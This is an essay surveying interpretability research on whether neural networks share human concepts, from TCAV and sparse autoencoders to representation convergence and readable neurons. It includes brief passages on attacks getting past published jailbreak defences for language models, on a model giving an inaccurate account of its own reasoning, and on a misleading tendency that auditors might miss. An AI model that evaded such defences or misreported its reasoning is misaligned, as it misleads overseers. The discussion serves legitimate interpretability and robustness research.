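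The attack on KataGo is better evidence of a gap in competence than most adversarial pictures. Giving KataGo more time to search ahead made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. The errors are systematic. A person who understands what it means for stones to be surrounded can apply the idea to a ring of stones, even if they have never seen one. KataGo evaluates the shapes that occur in ordinary games well enough to beat every human champion, but it evaluates the ring incorrectly.

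Attempts to defend the programs support the same reading. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. If the programs had learned the general idea from the examples, these variations should have failed too.

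### Language and multimodal models

Training on varied captions instead of fixed labels hasn't removed the problem. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from captioned pictures and scores how well a picture matches a caption. Developers have built image encoders of this kind into many multimodal models. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". Starting from noise, the researchers produced pictures that scored 0.6, and these varied in about 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. For a caption of random letters, the pictures varied in about as many directions as for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP is old, so these results don't measure how fragile the newest models are.

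*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger image models generally resist attacks better than smaller ones, but larger language models don't do so consistently. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences meant to stop altered inputs from making language models break their rules. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

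A language model that answers a disguised harmful request may have failed to recognise it as harmful, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Only the first would be a fault in the model's concept of harm, or in how it applies that concept to unusual wording. The output looks the same either way, so researchers can't distinguish the two by attack success rates. They could compare the model's activations on the disguised request with those on a plain version, but they would first need a measure of "harmful" that stays reliable despite the disguise.

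## What other evidence is there that networks share human concepts?

A researcher who looks for stripes in a network will usually find a direction for them, even if the network sorts pictures in some other way. With TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), Kim and colleagues used example pictures to find a "striped" direction in a network's activations, then counted how often a small push along it would raise the zebra score. Because the researcher chooses the concept, TCAV can show whether stripes matter, but it can't show that the network divides up textures in a way nobody has a word for.

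A direction's name can be a loose description of what it represents. In one of their own checks, Kim and colleagues built a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the direction probably represented business suits.

### The direction depends on the pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for the directions of 32 concepts in a network that labels scenes, such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. They did this twice, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. Given one picture that contained the concept and one that didn't, the resulting classifiers ranked the two correctly 92% of the time with one collection and 88% with the other. But the two directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.09). The researchers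 also used the two collections to name 123 single neurons, and 60 got very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

There is a fairly innocent explanation for the directions. A classifier has to detect rocks, but it also has to ignore everything else that varies between pictures. If the activations for pictures with and without rocks form two roughly bell-shaped clouds, the best direction for separating them is

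$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without rocks, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each cloud. If one collection shows rocks on beaches and the other shows them on mountainsides, the direction turns, even though the network responds to rocks exactly as before. So the low similarity doesn't show that the network lacks the concept "rock". It does show that there is no single "rock direction" waiting inside the network, and that anyone who uses such a direction will get results that depend on whose photographs they chose.

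The random comparison pictures also add some noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5, which means no effect, in the next. They proved that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The final score can still be unstable because it counts only whether each zebra picture's sensitivity is above zero, so a tiny shift in the direction can change whether a picture at zero counts. Averaging over several runs fixes this, but it doesn't help if the striped pictures themselves are unrepresentative.

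In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used artificial images in which they controlled the colour, texture and position of every shape. They could make a direction for "stripes on the left", which a careless user would have labelled "stripes". They also showed that directions for the same concept in two layers have different effects on the network, and that a direction can carry a related concept along with the intended one. They still think the method is worth using if users compare several layers and check related concepts and positions.

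Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the method without touching the network. They altered the example pictures of stripes by at most 8 steps out of 255, choosing the change $\delta$ to each picture $x$ that minimised

$$\|f(x+\delta) - \mu\|$$

where $f$ gives the activations at one layer and $\mu$ is the average for unrelated pictures. With these examples, TCAV no longer found stripes important for zebras. When they moved pictures of corgis towards the average for honeycomb textures instead, corgis appeared to be important for recognising honeycomb. Changes designed on one network also worked on others, including a vision transformer.

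TCAV correctly shows that the network's activations for the altered pictures are unlike its activations for stripes. The mistake is assuming that a picture that looks striped to a person puts the network in a "striped" state, an assumption that adversarial examples also violate.

### Does TCAV impose concepts or discover them?

Daniel Filan and the interpretability researcher Peter Hase discussed this on Filan's podcast AXRP, in the episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Filan recalled an early worry that the method imposed human concepts on networks, but said it had also shown that networks represent concepts as directions, about five years before the rest of the field worked this out. Hase agreed that the work had taught the field something lasting. Methods that start without a human concept, such as sparse autoencoders, can also impose human concepts, because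 somebody still has to look at perhaps ten examples and decide what they have in common. "It's an art. It's hardly a science," Hase said. People may notice the patterns that make sense to them and miss the ones the model uses.

Filan then said a method that assumes a lot may only return its assumptions, but it's hard to tell whether one that assumes very little has worked. Hase suggested comparing methods by what they help people do, such as correcting a model's mistakes. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but a direction can be useful even if its label is wrong. A better test of shared concepts would compare how well "striped" and rival labels such as "high-contrast repeating texture" predict the network's response to new pictures.

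### What sharing a concept would involve

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Someone who has learned a concept can tell which things it applies to and can use it. A child has learned addition, for example, if she can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

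The evidence on this comes from three kinds of measurement:

- Similar judgements: the network and people give the same answers, for instance that a dog is more like a wolf than like a bus.
- Similar geometry: things that lie close together in one system's representation also lie close together in the other's.
- Similar use: the network applies the concept to new cases and draws conclusions from it as a person would.

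Systems can be alike in one of these respects and differ in the others. TCAV shows that a human distinction can be read from the activations and that the output is sensitive to it, but this doesn't quite measure similarity in any of them.

### Why the world might supply the concepts

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect networks to share human concepts. Most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away from it. A gas contains a huge number of moving molecules, but for most purposes only its temperature, pressure and volume matter. The hypothesis is that the concepts people use are short summaries like these, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same ones because the world makes them useful.

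In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which one system's concept must be translatable into another's. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as the two halves of a sealed container of gas. A summary $\Lambda$ is natural if

1. once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ says nothing more about $X_2$;
2. $\Lambda$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Temperature roughly fits this description. We can measure it from either half, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about one half from the jostling of molecules in the other. Now suppose that another agent makes the same predictions but explains the link between the halves with its own summary $M$, so that the halves are independent given $M$. We can work out the temperature, $\Lambda$, from either half, so given $M$, $\Lambda$ must be independent of itself. That is possible only if $M$ fixes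 its value. The other agent's summary therefore contains the temperature, though it may contain other information too.

This argument assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and nobody has shown that concepts like "dog" or "honest" meet its conditions. It also doesn't show that a network would store the temperature in a form that researchers could find. In a 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that the mathematics available then fell well short of supporting the hypothesis for real minds.

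### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim and tries to measure it. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them.

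To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues take $n$ pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the $k$ pictures that lie nearest to it in the vision model's activations, $A_i$. They also find the $k$ captions nearest to its own caption in the language model's activations, $B_i$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

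The test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and $k = 10$. A typical pair of models scores 0.135, which means that their two lists of ten neighbours share 1.35 entries on average. By chance, the lists would share about 0.1 entries.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. They acknowledge that differences between the senses may limit this convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

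The score compares the geometry of networks only with that of other networks, so two networks could match perfectly on a distinction that no person has ever made. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates the question of whether models share distinctions from the question of whether those distinctions can be translated into human vocabulary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to a different inference, from measured similarity between models to the metaphysical claim that reality is unified.

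### How much do the models really agree?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity scores rise as models get wider, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore used a control that randomises the data rather than the network. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layers, and used the results to correct the real scores.

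After the correction, the upward trend mostly disappeared in measures that compare the whole layout. Neighbours still overlapped, although the exact distances to them didn't match. Gröger and colleagues propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers may have removed the trend, so whether the whole layout converges remains an open question.

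*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with comparing neighbours in small collections too. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so the two models agree because there is no closer match. With millions of pictures, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. High scores are still possible with the larger collections, where pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

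The agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues used one neighbour for every hundred pictures in the collection, however large it grew. Vision and language models therefore share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information isn't the main reason the details differ. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

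That last result may have been partly due to poor captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models' scores on a test of general knowledge with their similarity to a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Performance on maths problems was not significantly correlated with similarity. With good captions, the similarity between vision and language models was above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, as in the original study, so their results support the trend without addressing the objection about fine detail.

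Some of the disagreement may come from how language models learn. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training pairs up examples of the same underlying states. Predicting the next word only partly resembles this kind of training. A text model with 109 million weights matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also argues that models converge, reporting that 44 encoders largely agree on the direction from one example to another even when they place the examples differently.

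Koepke and colleagues' result weakens the Platonic hypothesis more than it weakens the idea of shared concepts. The word "dog" covers every breed and pose, so two systems could both have the concept and identify the same pictures as dogs, yet differ on which two dogs are most alike. There is also some evidence that people would recognise the shared layout. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on semantic distinctions that match human judgements, such as which picture best fits a caption.

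### Which is the odd one out?

Psychologists can compare a model's concepts with people's more directly by showing three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a bus, and asking which is the odd one out. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million of people's answers, covering 1,854 everyday objects. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question. For an image network, they can calculate the similarity $x_i \cdot x_j$ between the activations for each pair of pictures, and count the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice.

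Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, did this for a wide range of image networks. Guessing would match a third of human answers, and because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could match only about 67%. Larger networks were no closer to people than smaller ones, and architecture hardly mattered. Training data and objective mattered much more. This weakens the hope that scale alone will lead networks to human concepts, since vision models can become more similar to one another without matching people any better.

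But a simple linear adjustment, fitted to one set of human judgements, brought the networks much closer to human judgements in two other sets. The networks therefore seem to represent many of the properties that people use, but weight them differently. They represented food and animals well, and royal and sports-related objects poorly.

Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, simulated millions of odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG-16, an older image network. They found about 70 dimensions, or properties, that explained the choices, close to the number found for people. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network's were much more often visual, such as shape, colour or texture. The network's dimensions looked easy to name,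 but they differed substantially from the human ones when compared directly. So a network can choose the same odd one out as a person for a different reason.

Multimodal and language models seem to represent objects in a more human way. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million answers from a language model and a model that also accepts images. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The models grouped objects much as people do, and the dimensions matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

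Du and colleagues derived these dimensions from the models' answers, whereas Mahner and colleagues measured the geometry of a network's activations. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what dogs and wolves have in common, and could use them to reproduce human judgements without organising its own processing in the same way. It would still have learned something about human concepts, but an interpretability researcher couldn't tell from its answers what to expect inside the model.

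In a later *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue that image networks miss part of the human hierarchy of concepts, which runs from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, to broad ones, such as living and non-living things. They trained one model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models matched human judgements better at several levels of the hierarchy. They also performed better on unfamiliar pictures, which suggests that the human arrangement of concepts is useful for more than imitating people.

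All these studies use recognisable objects, so they can show that a network groups dogs with wolves, but not what else it would group with them. Model metamers show that a network can group noise with them too.

### Knowing the definition but misapplying the concept

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether language models can use the concepts they define. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as rhyme schemes and cognitive biases. The models defined them correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to apply the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

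Models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong when they had to judge whether something was an example of a concept they had defined. Their error score was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing, which gets half the questions wrong. They failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

The argument is that a test designed for people works only if the test-taker misunderstands things in the ways people do. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always complete one, so a teacher may reasonably stop after the explanation. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, a good definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept. This is some of the strongest evidence against shared concepts that comes from how models use them, because the models define concepts as people do but differ from people in judging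 what counts as an example.

The size of the gap between models and people is less clear. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, so the fair comparison is with people who answered the same questions after giving a correct definition. Some of the failures may also be lapses in performance. For example, a model that receives text as chunks of letters has difficulty choosing a word with the right sound to complete a rhyme. The models tested were the leading ones of early 2025, so error rates may be much lower now.

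### Adding up in an unfamiliar way

A model can also reach the right answer by one method and then describe a different, human one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

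The model's judgement and its description of its reasoning match a person's here, but its procedure is different. That is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as an explanation of its internals. It is weaker evidence that the model has unfamiliar concepts, since "ends in 5" and "somewhere in the nineties" are ordinary ideas, and people who do mental arithmetic quickly often combine an estimate with a last digit.

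Other models seem to use stranger ingredients. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, using values like

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

for $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. On the circle with $T = 10$, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, and that is where numbers ending in 5 sit. Nobody learns to add like this at school, but anyone who has read this paragraph can follow it.

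*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) studied some of the same models and described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. The two descriptions may be compatible, with the circles describing how the models store numbers and the heuristics describing what single neurons do with them. But having two descriptions of how a model adds is also another example of the identifiability problem, and researchers have to agree on how it adds before they can say whether it adds as people do.

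### The same picture with different insides

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good outputs imply a well-organised network. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For comparison, they used gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections, to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

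The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures of a skull. The researchers then varied single weights. In the bred network, one weight might open and close the mouth, and another might make an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a skull. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network splits a single idea, such as the symmetry of the face, into disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ideas. They suspect that large models have the same flaw, and that it limits their creativity and ability to generalise.

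This shows that identical judgements don't guarantee a similar organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. A network trained on one picture of a skull has no examples from which to learn that mouths open, while a network trained on millions of faces has many. The bred networks also had an advantage, because people chose a recognisable picture at every step, which favours networks whose parts make sense to people. Comparing large networks that reached the same accuracy through different kinds of training would be more informative.

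### Concepts that people lack but can learn

If a network has a concept that people don't, they may still be able to learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien only if nobody could ever understand it. Chess allows a test of this, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for new ideas and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, as follows:

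1. Find directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguish some chess positions from others, without starting from a human label.
2. Train a weaker program on positions that illustrate each direction. Keep the direction only if the program then chooses AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
3. Discard concepts that are already common in human games.
4. Ask the grandmasters to solve positions that illustrate a concept, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and test them on new positions of the same kind.

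All four improved, according to Bau Lab's *Human Understanding & Self-Description*, course notes that summarise the study. Some positions called for quiet moves that create weaknesses much later, or for sacrificing the queen in unusual circumstances.

This study is a rare test of shared use, because the grandmasters had to find moves in positions they hadn't seen, and a plausible name for the concept would not have helped them. But it had only four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The second step also discarded any concepts that another program couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught, but not how much of its play depends on concepts that can't.

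People may also learn from a program without anyone extracting its concepts. Bau Lab's notes describe a study by Shin and colleagues (2023) of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players' decisions improved and they tried more moves nobody had played before. Unlike the chess study, the Go study doesn't show which ideas the players picked up, or whether their reasons for the new moves resembled the program's.

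In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for any machine concepts that people have no words for. They say a new word should be general enough to use in other contexts but specific enough to be informative. To teach a language model a word, they add one entry to its vocabulary and train only the vector for that entry. They made one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

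In these examples, people conveyed concepts to machines, since the researchers already knew what they wanted each word to mean. In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and colleagues tried the other direction, asking a model to explain the new words in ordinary English. They checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Many explanations passed, including some that contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary English words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in much the same way. A person who judged those explanations by reading them would have rejected them.

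## Are a network's neurons and features readable after all?

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's concepts among directions in its activations, not among its neurons. Most of the field does the same, because by about 2020 researchers had concluded that many neurons can't be understood individually. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that conclusion at OpenAI, withdrew it in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

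### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image network that Google researchers built in 2014. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, one of the later layers, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied it in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), partly using feature visualisation, which starts with noise and adjusts the picture step by step to make a neuron more active. The resulting pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to something that cats and cars share.

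They also described a circuit that suggested how such mixtures arise. A neuron in one layer detects cars and sends its signal to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. The network seemed to be using superposition, storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so the two would seldom interfere.

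If that reading is right, the grouping is nearly arbitrary. The network could just as well have grouped cars with birds, and studying the pictures that most activate a neuron won't explain why they are grouped together. *Zoom In* mentioned two possible solutions, "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or training networks in which polysemantic neurons don't form. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt at the first, and they dominated the field for several years. Superposition became a premise of later work. For example, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) assumes that it causes polysemantic neurons.

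But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. In 2023 Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights can happen to favor the same neuron for two features, and training then reinforces both.

Besides the cat-and-car neuron, some evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from its curve detectors, neurons that each respond to a curve at a particular angle. Some angles have no such neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions for some of these missing angles. If a network detects a curve that no single neuron represents, its neurons can't be the full list of its features. A sceptic could answer that a curve at an in-between angle activates the neurons for the two nearest angles, and that the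 autoencoder has merely assigned a direction to their joint activation.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a network represents a fixed set of features using fewer neurons than features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should recover roughly the same set. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred when the starting values changed. TopK autoencoders were less stable than an older type, although TopK had recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. A dictionary's stability is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, at least if the artificial data resemble real activations.

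The low overlap may be fairly harmless. If the model has many more than 131,000 features, each dictionary could be capturing a different subset of them. The effects of enlarging a dictionary are more concerning. One entry for mathematics splits into entries for algebra, geometry and so on. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found that general entries also fail to activate in some cases they should cover, which they call absorption. An entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" activated instead.

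The training objective causes this. Suppose that "short" activates two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, $s$ for "starts with S" and $w$ for the word itself. An accurate dictionary uses both entries, so if the penalty adds up the entries' values, it is $1 + 1 = 2$. The autoencoder can instead point its "short" entry along $s + w$, which rebuilds the same activations with one entry and a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on "short". Anyone who used that entry as a detector would find that it worked on most words and missed a few for no visible reason, which hardly matters for spelling but would matter for an entry labelled "deception".

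In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions learned by the first. The direction for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The method does not determine whether Einstein or the three parts are the real unit, which counts against the hope that autoencoders would yield one canonical list of features. The result is no evidence that the network's concepts are strange, because people have all four.

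In a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, then a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned whether a list of features would be enough to explain a network. He accepts the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong form is that a network consists of such features and the connections between them, so a complete catalogue of these would be a complete explanation. Smith objects that a system can follow a policy without representing it anywhere. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who discussed a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". That is a true and useful description of how the program plays, but no line of its code mentions getting the queen out early. A language model's tendency to mislead its users could also be unrepresented, in which case an auditor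 would not find it even in a complete catalogue of the model's features.

### The case for clean neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also thinks the dictionaries went wrong, but he argues that this is because the network's own neurons were the right units all along. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of his essay, reports that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Cat faces and the fronts of cars both narrow to a V. Fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

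On this account, the whiskers were a side effect of feature visualisation. The training photographs are full of cats and dogs, so a picture adjusted to excite the neuron as much as possible also gains whiskers and fur. When Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the path that real photographs take through the network, the whiskers disappeared.

Unlike "cats and cars", the V explanation predicts how the neuron will respond to things that are neither. Drawings of plain Vs would be a cleaner test than fireboats, as would cat faces with the V made rounder. The 2020 article also listed cats' legs among what excites the neuron, and the V explanation has to account for those too. A long enough search will nearly always find some shape that two unrelated objects share, so a single neuron can't show how often a hidden resemblance explains a neuron's mixed responses.

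Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is stronger, because superposition predicts something specific there. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read the combination back out, and he reports that none does. According to Leiphone, his team traced the signals and deleted connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. These objects include dogs and cars seen from the front, and the signal then flows on to both dog and car circuits. Cammarata adds that the 2020 article showed no other circuit of this kind, and that he has never seen another and knows of none in print.

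He blames the unreadable late layers on InceptionV1's design, which made them overflow, and on weak tools that made them look worse than they were. The circuits researchers had earlier offered a similarly mundane explanation for messy neurons in the early layers. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* suggests that the training signal had not reached these layers very well, and notes that the network predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which both make deep networks much easier to train.

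Cammarata then trained versions of the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the improved network, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easily interpretable, whereas almost none had been interpretable in the original, even though the model size and training data were the same. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

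Since the improved network was no bigger, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the original was so hard to read, which seriously weakens the usual explanation. The implications for the original network's neurons are less clear. *Zoom In* had already listed training a network without polysemantic neurons as one of two possible solutions, and its success is compatible with superposition in networks that lack the improvements. Cammarata responds that he also retrained the original design, followed its least legible neurons, and saw their responses spread to neighbouring features.

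He also tried to force superposition to appear. Leiphone reports that he cut one of the earlier layers from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so everything had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were readable, and one neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten detectors for different angles. The experiment is clever but perhaps not a hard test of the theory, because superposition helps only if features are seldom active together, and curves are in nearly every photograph. A late layer that has to represent thousands of rare objects would be a harder test.

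Leiphone also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times wider than that of the original neurons, and infers that the features may be artefacts of the tool. That inference goes too far, because a broad feature can still be one that the network uses. But the result does undercut the claim that autoencoders turn messy neurons into clean parts.

### Branches, or just-so stories?

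Cammarata offers another explanation, recursive generalisation, for neurons that do respond to odd assortments. In his account, a neuron comes to respond to new, related things during training, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In Leiphone's example from vision, a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, then round things, then dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli.

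A long enough chain of resemblances can connect any set of responses. If readers could choose the links after seeing a neuron's responses, no neuron would ever count as an arbitrary mixture, and the theory that such chains explain neurons couldn't be tested. Cammarata watched neurons develop during training, which makes a test possible. The theory predicts that at each stage a new response will resemble one the neuron already has, and superposition gives no reason to expect this. Researchers could sharpen the test by shuffling the new responses among neurons and asking judges, who don't know which are real, to link each one to the neuron's earlier responses. If the judges linked the shuffled responses just as easily, the chains would not be evidence for the theory.

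The "diy" neuron also shows that a neuron can be readable without matching a human concept. Anyone can follow the steps from "iy" to "do it yourself", one by spelling and one by meaning, but nobody has a concept that covers both.

### What counts as one job?

In the essay, Cammarata measures readability in language models by counting poles, the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of a neuron's range, because the two ends can mean different things. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

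The older figures are much lower. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't evidence about networks alone. Running the new audit on the old models would help separate the causes.

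Cammarata acknowledges that the number is imprecise. It depends on how weak a response one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter auditor might count those as extra functions. The number also depends on whether one treats, say, similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He included a figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns readers not to rely on it too heavily.

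He also thinks that closer inspection improves the score. The auditing tool attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding words. That correction is probably right, but a fair audit would search as hard for hidden mixtures of functions in the neurons that passed.

A high share of describable neurons also doesn't show that training made them describable. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on random networks scored well for interpretability, so researchers should run the same audit on an untrained copy of Qwen before relying on the 90% figure.

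### Can a description stand in for the neuron?

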